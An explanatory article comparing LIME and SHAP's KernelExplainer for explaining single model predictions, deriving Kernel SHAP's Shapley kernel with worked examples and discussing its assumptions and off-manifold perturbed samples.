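# Assumptions that KernelExplainer shares with LIME, and the problems they cause for Shapley-based explanations

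## How LIME and KernelExplainer explain one prediction

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a row of inputs, called features (such as a patient's age, temperature and symptoms), and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient has flu. A person can trace how a small model computes this number, but in practice nobody can do so for a random forest of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights, even with full access to the model. Such a model is called a black box because a user can feed it inputs and read its outputs but learns little from looking inside.

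LIME and KernelExplainer are software that explains single predictions of black-box models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. KernelExplainer is part of shap, an open-source Python library, and implements a method called Kernel SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derived Kernel SHAP from LIME by keeping LIME's regression and changing its weights so that the result is the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory.

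Both methods give local explanations, which concern the prediction for one input and do not describe how the model behaves elsewhere. That input is called the explained instance and is usually written x. The explanation is a list of attributions, one number per feature, each giving that feature's share in the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" with positive numbers, as contributing to the prediction, and "no fatigue" with a negative number, as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to rely on the prediction.

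The LIME paper gives an example in which such a list exposed a bad model. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of held-out posts right. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high attributions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to the dataset, which its accuracy alone did not reveal.

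LIME and KernelExplainer are model-agnostic, which means they can explain any kind of model that they can call as a function. They can therefore get information about the model only by changing the explained instance, passing the changed versions to the model and recording the outputs. Both methods do this many times, then summarise the outputs with a simple additive model, the surrogate. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

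### LIME step by step

LIME first describes the explained instance in terms a person can understand. The model's own features are often unsuitable for this. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode the meaning of words, and an attribution for the 212th number in an embedding would not help a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore separate the model's features from the interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros. For a text, each entry shows whether a word is present (1) or absent (0). For an image, each entry does the same for a super-pixel, a contiguous patch of similar pixels. The explained instance has a 1 in every entry because all of its own words or patches are present.

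The choice of representation limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the prediction.

LIME then makes perturbed samples, which are artificial inputs, some close to the original and some far from it. The 2016 algorithm picks a random number, keeps that many of the instance's components, chosen at random, and switches off the rest. The result is a new list of ones and zeros, z′. LIME converts this list into an input z that the model accepts, such as the original text with some words missing, and runs the model on it. The output f(z) becomes the sample's label. Nobody needs to judge whether the shortened text is about atheism, because the surrogate has to reproduce the model's answers, right or wrong.

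Each sample also gets a weight according to its distance from the explained instance. The weighting function is the proximity kernel, and Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential one:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here D is a distance, such as cosine distance for texts or Euclidean distance for images, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. A sample identical to x has weight 1. The weight is about 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.02 at 2σ.

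The last step fits the surrogate. In general form, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly the candidate g reproduces the outputs of f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow G to be anything a person can read, including decision trees and lists of rules, but the version they build and test uses linear models, and L is then a weighted sum of squared errors:

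$$L(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The surrogate g multiplies each entry of z′, which is one or zero, by a coefficient and adds up the results. The penalty Ω is zero if the surrogate uses at most K components and infinite otherwise. If a user can cope with ten words, setting K to ten limits the explanation to ten words.

Finding the best K components exactly would mean trying every possible selection, which takes far too long, so the 2016 algorithm approximates the search in two stages. It first selects K components with a lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes the coefficients of weak components to zero, and then fits an ordinary weighted least-squares regression to them. According to LIME's current documentation, the package now selects components by other means by default (the lasso remains an option) and then fits a ridge regression, which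 shrinks large coefficients a little without removing any. Along with the coefficients and an intercept, the fitting function returns the surrogate's R², which measures how much of the variation in the model's outputs the surrogate reproduces, and the surrogate's prediction for the explained instance. A user can compare this prediction with the model's real output, which LIME's procedure doesn't force it to match.

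Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's output with a photograph that Google's Inception network, an image classifier, labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. They limited the explanation for each label to ten super-pixels and greyed out the rest of the picture. The fretboard stood out in the explanation for "electric guitar", a wrong label that a person could also have chosen.

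### Samples from texts, images and tables

The LIME package has three versions for different types of data, and they turn a list of ones and zeros back into a real input in quite different ways.

For text, when the entry for "Posting" is 0, LIME by default removes every occurrence of the word from the document and passes the remaining text to the classifier. If the classifier depends on word order, the user can have LIME treat each position separately. LIME then replaces the hidden word with a dummy word so that the other words keep their positions. Explanations cover only words that occur in the document, and LIME never tests the effect of adding a word.

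Images have no obvious equivalent of deletion, because every pixel needs some colour. The 2016 paper greys out the patch. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as replacing it with an average of neighbouring pixels. The current LIME package fills patches that are off with pixels from a second image. Users can also supply a different algorithm for dividing the image into patches.

LIME's version for tables matters most for a comparison with KernelExplainer and least resembles the 2016 description. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) points out that the original proposal was for text and images, and that the table version came with the public software. By default, this version first divides each numerical feature into four quartile bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical study of this version, describes the sampling that follows. For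 every feature, LIME picks one of the four bins at random, with equal probability and independently of the other features. It then draws a number from each chosen bin, combines these numbers into a row and passes the row to the model. For the regression, it records a 1 for each feature whose bin matches the explained instance's bin, and a 0 for the rest.

Suppose a model predicts the price of an 80-square-metre flat, and the second quartile of area runs from 65 to 90 square metres. A sample with an area of 70 square metres still gets a 1 for area, because 70 and 80 fall in the same quartile. The attribution therefore applies to the range 65 to 90, not to the exact value 80. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives an example on the Boston house price dataset in which each bar stands for a bin of a feature. One bar shows that a low value of the variable for lower-status population raised the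 predicted price.

The quartiles also determine how far the samples lie from the explained instance. Each feature matches with a probability of one in four, so with ten features a sample matches the explained instance on two or three on average, and on all ten about once in a million draws. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), which documents LIME's caveats in a standard format, describes samples drawn this way as resembling a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and treats the proximity weights as the correction.

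Categorical features, such as a flat's district, need no bins. LIME draws each category with the frequency it has in the training data and records a 1 if it matches the explained instance's category. If the user turns off the bins for numerical features, LIME draws their values from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data. A further option centres this distribution on the explained instance instead.

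### The Shapley value

KernelExplainer replaces LIME's proximity weights with weights that lead to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. In a cooperative game with M players, a value function v gives the amount that each coalition, or group of players, would earn without the others. The Shapley value divides what all M players earn together when each player's contribution depends on who else is there.

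Shapley's solution is to add the players one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in earnings. That change can depend on the order in which the players are added, so a player's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee use a game of this kind in one of their experiments. Three men answer quiz questions, and the group earns one dollar for each question that its best member got right. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none, so the group earns $5. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second, but only $1 if he arrives after, because the group already has $4. Each happens in half of the orders, so his share is the average, $3. The second man adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after, so his share is $2. The third man never adds anything and gets nothing. The shares add up to the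 group's $5. They add up to the group's earnings in any game where a group with no members earns nothing, because the additions in each order add up to what the full group earns.

Listing all the orders is wasteful, since what a player adds depends only on who is already there and not on the sequence in which they came. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula. With F for the set of all players and |S| for the number of players in a coalition S, the Shapley value of player i is

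$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i. The bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Of the M! possible orders, |S|!(M−|S|−1)! fit this description, because the players before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (M−|S|−1)! ways. With three players, the fraction is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 when i comes last. For the first man in the quiz, the sum is 5/3 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/3 = 3, as before.

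To apply this to a prediction, we treat the features as players and the model's output as their earnings. The earnings of all the players together are f(x), the model's prediction for the explained instance. The earnings of a smaller coalition are harder to define, because they should be the model's output when it has only those features, and most models cannot run with features missing. An older method retrains the model on every subset of features, which requires up to 2^M models for M features, or more than a thousand for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Kernel SHAP keeps the one model and fills in the missing features with values from other rows of data.

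### KernelExplainer step by step

A user gives KernelExplainer a model, an input to explain and a background dataset. The background dataset is a table of other rows with the same features, often some or all of the training data. According to the current SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer uses it to simulate missing features. Ideally, one would find a feature's impact by setting it to "missing", but most models cannot handle missing values, so KernelExplainer replaces the feature with the values it takes in the background dataset.

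KernelExplainer first chooses coalitions, which here are sets of features that keep their original values. It uses all 2^M coalitions when the number of features, M, is small. When M is large it uses a sample of them, so the attributions are estimates.

For each coalition it then splices the explained instance with the background rows. It makes one copy of every background row and writes the explained instance's values over the features in the coalition, leaving the other features as the background row has them. Take the flat of 80 square metres again, on the fifth floor and 2 kilometres from the centre, with a background dataset of just two flats. One measures 50 square metres and is on the first floor, 6 kilometres out, and the other measures 110 square metres and is on the third floor, 10 kilometres out. Four of the eight coalitions look like this:

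| Features kept from the explained flat | Spliced row from the first background flat | Spliced row from the second background flat |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 m², floor 1, 6 km | 110 m², floor 3, 10 km |
| area | 80 m², floor 1, 6 km | 80 m², floor 3, 10 km |
| area and floor | 80 m², floor 5, 6 km | 80 m², floor 5, 10 km |
| all three | 80 m², floor 5, 2 km | 80 m², floor 5, 2 km |

Every spliced row goes to the model, and KernelExplainer averages the outputs within each coalition. If the model predicts 210,000 euros for the first row with only the area kept and 190,000 for the second, the value of the coalition that consists of area alone is 200,000. Written out for n background rows b⁽¹⁾ to b⁽ⁿ⁾, with S for the features kept and S̄ for the others, the value function is

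$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The explanation starts from the value of the empty coalition, which is the model's average output over the background dataset, and the value of the full coalition is f(x).

A value function like this is called marginal because the replacement values come from the background rows regardless of the values that the explained instance keeps. The second row of the table would have the same floor and distance whether the explained flat measured 80 square metres or 800. Lundberg and Lee, however, define SHAP values using the expected output given the features in the coalition. They derive the marginal version by assuming that the features are independent, which they present as an optional simplification. KernelExplainer relies on this assumption whenever it splices rows.

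In KernelExplainer, a 1 means that the feature has exactly its original value, without the bins used in LIME's table version. LIME's regression uses one model output for each perturbed sample, while KernelExplainer's uses, for each coalition, the average output over one perturbed sample per background row. The model must therefore produce an output for every combination of coalition and background row, which is why the documentation's advice is to summarise a large background dataset or use a single reference row.

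KernelExplainer now has a list of coalitions and a value for each, and fits an additive surrogate to them, as LIME does:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\dots,\phi_M}\; \sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

In this formula φ₀ is the intercept, φ₁ to φ_M are the attributions, and the binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. The weight π is the Shapley kernel. It depends only on how many features a coalition keeps and, unlike LIME's kernel, does not fall steadily as more features change. With ten features, a coalition that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, about seventy times the weight of a coalition that keeps five (0.0014). So an input that shares only one feature with the explained instance counts as much as an input that shares all but one. Seldon's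 *KernelSHAP*, the documentation of another package that builds on shap, gives an intuitive reason: most of the information about a feature's effect comes from leaving out that feature alone or everything else. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with all coalitions in the sum, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

The denominator of π is zero for the empty and the full coalition, so their weight is infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, restates this by dropping the two coalitions from the sum of errors and turning them into conditions that the surrogate must meet exactly. The intercept must equal the average output over the background dataset, and the intercept plus all the attributions must equal the prediction. Every row of attributions from KernelExplainer therefore adds up to the difference between the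 model's output and its average output. In Seldon's illustration, the average output is 0.1 and the difference to explain is 0.3. The attributions for age, body-mass index, sex and the other features add up to that 0.3, and the one for sex is negative.

Software can meet the two conditions in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee use them to eliminate two of the unknowns before solving the regression. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a package for R and Python that computes Shapley values with a different value function, replaces the infinite weight with a large constant such as one million. A short demonstration program in the SHAP documentation does the same with 10,000. It explains a linear model with four features, using one reference row of zeros and all sixteen coalitions. Its four attributions match KernelExplainer's to every digit shown, and the sum of the intercept and attributions differs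 from the true output of about 9.55 only in the eleventh decimal place. The attributions can also be checked by hand, because in this simple model each one is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and the reference value.

Two other options affect how to read the attributions. If the model returns a probability, the user can have KernelExplainer convert it to log-odds first, so that the attributions add up in log-odds instead of percentage points. KernelExplainer can also run a lasso before the regression to limit how many features receive an attribution, much as LIME does. The current release does this by default.

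### Fever and cough

Lundberg and Lee give an example that is small enough to work through completely. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with fever alone or cough alone, and 2 with both. The explained instance is a patient who has both, so the prediction is 2. For the background, take a single row with neither symptom. Splicing then produces four inputs, one for each coalition:

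| Symptoms kept | Model's score | Surrogate's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fever | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| cough | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| fever and cough | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders. If fever is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, a contribution of +5, and cough then lowers the score to 2, a contribution of −3. If cough is added first, cough contributes +5 and fever −3. Each symptom therefore has a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

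The regression reaches the same numbers by another route. The conditions for the empty and the full coalition fix the intercept at 0 and require the two attributions to add up to 2. If fever's attribution is a, cough's must be 2 − a, and one unknown is left. The Shapley kernel gives each single-symptom row a weight of 1/2, so the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5 - a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(5 - (2 - a)\bigr)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + a)^2$$

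Its derivative is 2a − 2, which is zero at a = 1. Fever gets 1 and cough gets 1.

The third column of the table comes from this surrogate. The conditions force it to match the model exactly at the two ends, but it predicts 1 for a patient with a single symptom, when the model's score is 5. No other attributions that meet the conditions would do better. An attribution of +1 for fever suggests that this patient would score lower without the fever, but the score would actually rise from 2 to 5.

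Lundberg and Lee showed the example to 30 people recruited online, asked them to divide the score between the symptoms, and took the most common answer. They report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. This is evidence about how people like to divide credit, but it has less bearing on whether they could predict the model's behaviour from the result.

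LIME's regression can run on the same four rows. If the proximity kernel halves the weight for each symptom removed, the patient with both symptoms has weight 1, the two single-symptom rows have 1/2 each and the row with neither has 1/4. With no penalty or conditions, weighted least squares gives an intercept of about 3.56 and an attribution of −1/3 for each symptom. The surrogate then predicts 2.89 for the explained instance, where the model's score is 2. The inputs, outputs and additive form of the surrogate are the same as before, but the attributions for fever and cough have changed from positive to negative. Both calculations are correct. LIME's weights favour the comparison between this patient and one with a single symptom, who scores higher. Kernel SHAP's two conditions require the attributions to sum to the difference between this patient's score and that of a patient with no symptoms,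 who scores 0.

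## What KernelExplainer takes over from LIME and what it changes

The two regressions for fever and cough used the same four rows and the same additive surrogate, yet their attributions had opposite signs. The difference came from settings that LIME's general formula leaves open: the loss L, the weights π and the complexity penalty Ω. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's own choices for these settings as heuristic. Theorem 2 of their 2017 paper gives the choices under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values.

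### Theorem 2

The theorem applies to a surrogate that adds up one coefficient for each feature present. It keeps LIME's weighted squared error as the loss L, summed over all 2^M coalitions of the M features, but uses the Shapley kernel for the weights π and sets the penalty Ω to zero. The surrogate therefore keeps a coefficient for every feature, however many there are.

Lundberg and Lee derive these settings from three properties. Local accuracy means that the surrogate matches the model's output for the explained instance. Missingness means that a component absent from the explained instance gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its attribution in the first model is not lower. For a given rule that turns lists of ones and zeros into inputs, only the Shapley values have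 all three properties, and the theorem gives a regression that computes them.

Replacing the infinite weights of the empty and the full coalition with a large finite number would not give exactly the same result. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places LIME and SHAP in one framework, shows that a weighted regression guarantees attributions with the right total only if both weights are infinite. In the fever and cough example, suppose the two end rows had a weight of 1/2 each, like the two single-symptom rows. The best fit would then have an intercept of 2 and attributions of 1 each. It would predict 2 for the patient with no symptoms, whose score is 0, and 4 for the patient with both, whose score is 2. This is still the best fit because it cuts the error on each single-symptom row from 4 to 2. In general, a weight of W on each end gives an intercept of 4/(2W + 1), which is 0.19 for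 a weight of 10 and 0.0002 for a weight of 10,000. The intercept reaches the correct value of 0 only as W goes to infinity. With two features, a finite weight leaves the attributions unchanged, but with three or more it usually changes them too.

### Why the regression returns Shapley values

The proof is easier with a simpler form of the weights. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) points out that, up to a constant factor, the Shapley kernel for a coalition of k features is

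$$w(k)=\frac{1}{\binom{M-2}{k-1}}$$

A constant factor multiplies every error equally and so has no effect on the best fit.

The infinite weights fix the intercept and the total of the attributions. What remains is to divide that total among the features. Take two features, i and j, and move a small amount from j's attribution to i's. The total stays the same, and so does the surrogate's output for every coalition that contains both features or neither. Only coalitions with exactly one of the two are affected. At the best fit, such a move cannot reduce the error, so the derivative of the error is zero. With T for a coalition that contains neither i nor j, this condition works out as

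$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{\sum_T w(|T|+1)\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T w(|T|+1)}$$

The difference between the attributions of i and j is therefore a weighted mean of how much more i adds than j when each joins the same coalition T. The binomial coefficient in w equals the number of coalitions T of a given size, so the kernel gives every size the same total weight. The bracket for a single T has weight |T|!(M−|T|−2)!/(M−1)!. Subtracting j's Shapley value from i's in the usual formula gives the same brackets with the same weights. The regression's attributions and the Shapley values thus have the same total and the same difference between every pair of features, so they are identical.

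The three quiz players from Lundberg and Lee's experiment provide a check. The first man earns $1 more than the second if each plays alone, and $1 more if each plays with the third, so his attribution must be $1 higher. The second earns $4 more than the third if each plays alone, and the same amount if each plays with the first, so his attribution must be higher by the average, $2. Since the attributions must add up to $5, they are $3, $2 and $0. With only three features, as here, the kernel gives equal weight to coalitions of one and of two. It needs at least four features before it weights the smallest and largest coalitions more heavily than those in between.

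Lundberg and Lee offer a shorter intuition: the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and the mean of a set of numbers is also its best least-squares estimate. One reviewer of their paper found the proof in the first version incomplete because its code compared the two methods' final values for one specific model, and the reviewer expected a more general check. In the revised review, the reviewer wrote that Lundberg and Lee had resolved these concerns. Both the regression and the Shapley formula produce attributions that are linear in the coalition values, so comparing the coefficients each applies to those values is enough. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) gives a similar proof, using value functions that are 1 for a single coalition and 0 for all others.

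The result is much older than LIME. According to Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, Charnes and colleagues solved the constrained regression in 1988 for all positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and identified the Shapley value as a special case. Faigle and Grabisch print the weight for that case as the binomial coefficient, but the result needs its reciprocal. The 1988 work appeared in a volume on econometrics, and Lundberg and Lee write in a footnote that they discovered the parallel while preparing their paper. They had published the kernel and the zero penalty a year before that paper in a short precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), where they called the attributions "expectation Shapley values".

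Faigle and Grabisch also prove that every rule for dividing earnings that is linear in the coalition values is the solution of some least-squares problem. With equal weights and no condition on the total, for instance, the regression returns the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's contributions over all coalitions equally. The fact that a regression produces Shapley values is therefore no reason to prefer them to other linear rules, and the case for them has to rest on the properties.

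### From a conditional expectation to an average row

Theorem 2 works with whatever values the coalitions have, and leaves open where those values come from. Lundberg and Lee deal with that separately, in equations 9 to 12 of their paper. With h_x for the rule that turns a list of ones and zeros z′ into an input, z for a random input from the data, S for the features kept and S̄ for the missing ones, the equations are

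$$\begin{aligned}
f(h_x(z')) &= E[f(z)\mid z_S] &&(9)\\
&= E_{z_{\bar S}\mid z_S}[f(z)] &&(10)\\
&\approx E_{z_{\bar S}}[f(z)] &&(11)\\
&\approx f\bigl([z_S,\,E[z_{\bar S}]]\bigr) &&(12)
\end{aligned}$$

Equation 9 defines SHAP values by the expected output given the features kept. For the flat of 80 square metres and the coalition that contains only area, this is the average prediction over flats of 80 square metres, with the floors and distances that such flats actually have. Equation 10 writes this expectation as an average over the missing features, without approximation.

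Equation 11 replaces this conditional value function with the marginal one, assuming that the missing features are independent of the kept ones. Every split into kept and missing features occurs in some coalition, so this amounts to assuming that all the features are independent of one another. The larger of the two background flats is also farther from the centre.

KernelExplainer stops at equation 11 when it has many background rows. Each spliced row takes its missing features from a single background row, so those features keep their relation to one another and lose only their relation to the kept features.

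In equation 12, one averages the rows and runs the model once, instead of running the model on many rows and averaging the outputs. Lundberg and Lee label this step "assume model linearity". A small example shows the error this can introduce. Suppose a model prices a flat at 3,000 euros per square metre, minus 1,000 euros times the square of its distance from the centre in kilometres, and ignores which floor it is on. The flat being explained has 80 square metres and is 2 kilometres from the centre, so the model values it at 236,000 euros. One background flat has 50 square metres at 6 kilometres and the other has 110 at 10, so their average row has 80 square metres at 8 kilometres.

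| Background | Starting value | Attribution of area | Attribution of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flats, outputs averaged | 172,000 | 0 | +64,000 |
| One average row | 176,000 | 0 | +60,000 |

Both rows of the table add up to 236,000, but their entries differ because the average of 6² and 10² is 68, while the square of the average distance is 64. If each kilometre cost a fixed 8,000 euros, distance would have an attribution of +48,000 with both backgrounds.

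KernelExplainer needs the model to be linear only when the user supplies one average row and reads the result as a comparison with the whole background population. Linearity isn't needed when outputs are averaged over many rows, or when the user wants a comparison with one particular row, such as the flat next door, because the attributions then explain the difference from that flat exactly. For a large background dataset, SHAP's documentation suggests summarising the rows with k-means, which groups similar rows and represents each group by its centre. The outputs then need to be roughly linear only within each group.

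Lundberg and Lee write that LIME's way of replacing features is equivalent to equation 12, but the match is only approximate. For text, LIME sets the count of a missing word to zero, whereas equation 12 uses the word's average count. In the newsgroup data, "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, so its average count is at least 0.22. LIME's version for tables draws random values and runs the model on each resulting row, which is closer to equation 11, except that it draws every feature separately.

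### Two senses of "linear"

LIME and KernelExplainer both use a linear surrogate, and equation 12 assumes a linear model, but "linear" means different things for the surrogate and the model. The surrogate is linear in the presence of features, so each feature adds a fixed amount if it is present and nothing if it is missing. Equation 12 assumes that the model is linear in the values of features, so each extra unit, such as a kilometre, changes the output by the same amount regardless of the feature values.

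In the flat-pricing model, price curves with distance, but area and distance contribute separately, so the surrogate reproduces the value of every coalition exactly. If price were instead area times a rate per square metre, it would be linear in each feature when the other is fixed. But restoring the flat's true area would then change the price by an amount that depends on whether its true rate is present. The surrogate adds a fixed amount for each feature, so it cannot reproduce this dependence.

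Mixing up the two senses leads to a common misreading. The SHAP documentation describes the attributions as "coefficients from a local linear regression", which is correct for the regression on ones and zeros. It is tempting to take such a coefficient as a slope, the effect of one more square metre. In the example above, each square metre adds 3,000 euros, yet area has an attribution of 0, because the explained flat has exactly the average area. In any linear model with independent features, the slope is likewise multiplied by the feature's difference from its average. (Lundberg and Lee, who state this rule, print the model's constant term as the intercept, but the sum comes out right only if the intercept is the average output.)

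### The inference behind both methods

Suppose KernelExplainer gives distance an attribution of +64,000, and a user concludes that this flat's location raised the model's valuation. A LIME user would draw a similar conclusion from a long bar for distance. In either case, the inference depends on six premises.

1. The model's outputs on altered inputs reveal how it treats the real input.
2. Replacing a feature's value amounts to removing the feature.
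3. Some features can change while the others keep their values, even if they go together in real data.
4. A sum with one number per feature describes their joint effect.
5. The weights pick out the comparisons that matter for the user's question.
6. A finite sample gives nearly the same attributions as a complete calculation would.

The first three premises can fail separately, though they are easy to confuse. The first fails when a network gives a strange output for a photograph with a grey patch because its training images had no such patches. This may happen even if the patches of the photograph vary independently. The second fails when a bank balance is set to zero to represent an unknown balance, because the model then receives a customer with no money. This is a problem even though many real customers have a balance of zero. The third fails for a flat of 20 square metres with six rooms,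 where each value is ordinary but the combination is implausible.

Of the premises on this list, Theorem 2 supports only the one about weights. It derives the weights from stated properties instead of leaving them to judgement. It takes the coalition values as given, so it doesn't address how the altered inputs were produced or whether the model's outputs on them are meaningful. It also doesn't require the surrogate to fit well between the empty and full coalitions. In the fever and cough example, the attributions are exact Shapley values even though the surrogate is off by 4 on both single-symptom rows. Finally, the theorem assumes that the regression covers all coalitions.

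When calculated completely, the attributions are by definition the Shapley values of a precisely defined value function, and this is true without any of these premises. But it is only a fact about the value function, and the doctor or the flat buyer wants to know how the model treats a real case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a method's results have meaning only relative to the assumptions that define them.

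LIME and KernelExplainer rely on each premise in somewhat different ways:

| Premise | LIME | KernelExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs reveal how the model treats the real one | Runs the model on texts with words deleted, images with patches covered, or artificial table rows | Runs the model on the explained instance spliced with background rows |
| Replacing a feature amounts to removing it | Deletes the word, fills the patch, or draws a value from another bin or category | Inserts values from the background rows and averages the outputs |
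| Features can vary separately | Switches components off at random; in tables, draws each feature independently of all the others | Takes the missing values together from one row, but ignores the values kept |
| A sum describes the joint effect | Fits an additive surrogate that need not match the prediction, and reports its R² | Fits an additive surrogate that must match the prediction and the average output |
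| The weights pick out the relevant cases | Gives less weight to samples farther from the explained instance; the kernel width is a free setting | Gives most weight to coalitions that keep very few or nearly all features; the formula has no free setting |
| A finite sample suffices | Draws random perturbed samples | Uses all coalitions when there are few features and a sample otherwise; the background dataset is also finite |

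### Which differences come from the theorem

The reviewer who questioned the proof also understood Kernel SHAP and LIME to be "identical except for the choice of weighting kernel". This is nearly right for the regression, if we count the two exact conditions as part of the kernel and ignore LIME's penalty. In Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, Kernel SHAP is a subclass of LIME that replaces only the regression, the weighting function and the way of choosing coalitions. It first draws the number of features to keep, with very small and very large numbers more likely than those in between, and then picks a random coalition of that size. Each coalition's chance of being picked is proportional to its Shapley kernel weight, so all partial coalitions can count equally in the regression. Missing features take their values from a single baseline, which is zero unless the user chooses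 another.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes the same kind of sampling for the original method and notes that LIME also fits its surrogate to a sampled dataset. KernelExplainer's default lasso step departs from the theorem because it reintroduces the feature selection that the zero penalty had removed.

The other differences between the LIME and shap packages, such as LIME's bins and KernelExplainer's averages over background rows, are design decisions unrelated to Theorem 2. One could build a version of LIME that uses whole background rows and no bins, or use the Shapley kernel with values drawn separately for each feature.

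This makes it hard to tell how much the weights matter by comparing the packages. In their 2016 precursor, Lundberg and Lee explained predictions of two decision trees, a dense one that used all 10 of its input features and a sparse one that used only 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. LIME's attributions differed noticeably in size from the Shapley values for the sparse tree, and LIME even reversed the direction of some effects for the dense tree. Lundberg and Lee attribute this to the kernel, but other differences between the two programs may have contributed. They compared LIME's open-source implementation with their own estimator, which used a debiased lasso (a lasso followed by a correction for the shrinkage it causes). The fever and cough calculation is a cleaner demonstration because it changed only the regression settings.

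## Perturbed samples as stand-ins for real inputs

Most of the inputs that LIME and KernelExplainer pass to a model are artificial. Anyone who reads the attributions as facts about a real flat or patient assumes that these perturbed samples are representative, which can mean two things here.

Samples can be representative in two senses. Their values can occur together in the same combinations, and in roughly the same proportions, as in the population. The model can also behave on them as it does on real data, so that a pattern in its outputs on the samples holds for real inputs too.

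A perturbed sample can be unrealistic and still show how the model works, and a realistic sample can fail to show this. Suppose a model prices flats at 3,000 euros per square metre plus 10,000 euros per room. It values a flat of 20 square metres with six rooms at 120,000 euros. No such flat exists, but the model applies the same rule to it as to every other flat, so the output still reflects that rule correctly. An overfitted model, by contrast, returns memorised prices for the flats in its training data and much rougher prices for other, equally ordinary flats. Even perfectly realistic samples then reveal little about how the model priced a flat from the training data.

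An explanation needs the model to behave as usual on the samples, whether or not they look real. This is hard to check, because a user who already knew the model's usual behaviour would not need an explainer. Resemblance to real data is easier to check and is good indirect evidence that the model is behaving as usual. Training fits a model's outputs only to inputs like the training data, and for other inputs the output depends on how that type of model extrapolates. For example, a decision tree that splits on area first may price a six-room flat of 20 square metres like other small flats, while a tree that splits on the number of rooms first may price it like a large one, even if both trees are equally accurate on real flats.

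### How impossible inputs arise

An input is off-manifold if its combination of feature values rarely or never occurs in real data. The manifold is the part of the feature space that real data occupy, and it is often thin because features constrain each other. LIME and KernelExplainer generate off-manifold inputs in different ways.

Suppose that a flat's area, number of rooms and number of windows always fall in the same quartile. LIME's tabular version picks a quartile for each feature separately, so all three agree in only one sample in sixteen, and the other fifteen are impossible. KernelExplainer combines features of the explained flat with features of a real background flat, so a sample is impossible only when the two flats are in different quartiles. A quarter of the background flats are in the same quartile as the explained flat, so three quarters of the samples are impossible for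 any coalition that keeps one or two of the three features. With ten such features, KernelExplainer's share would still be three quarters, while LIME would produce a possible flat about once in 262,000 samples.

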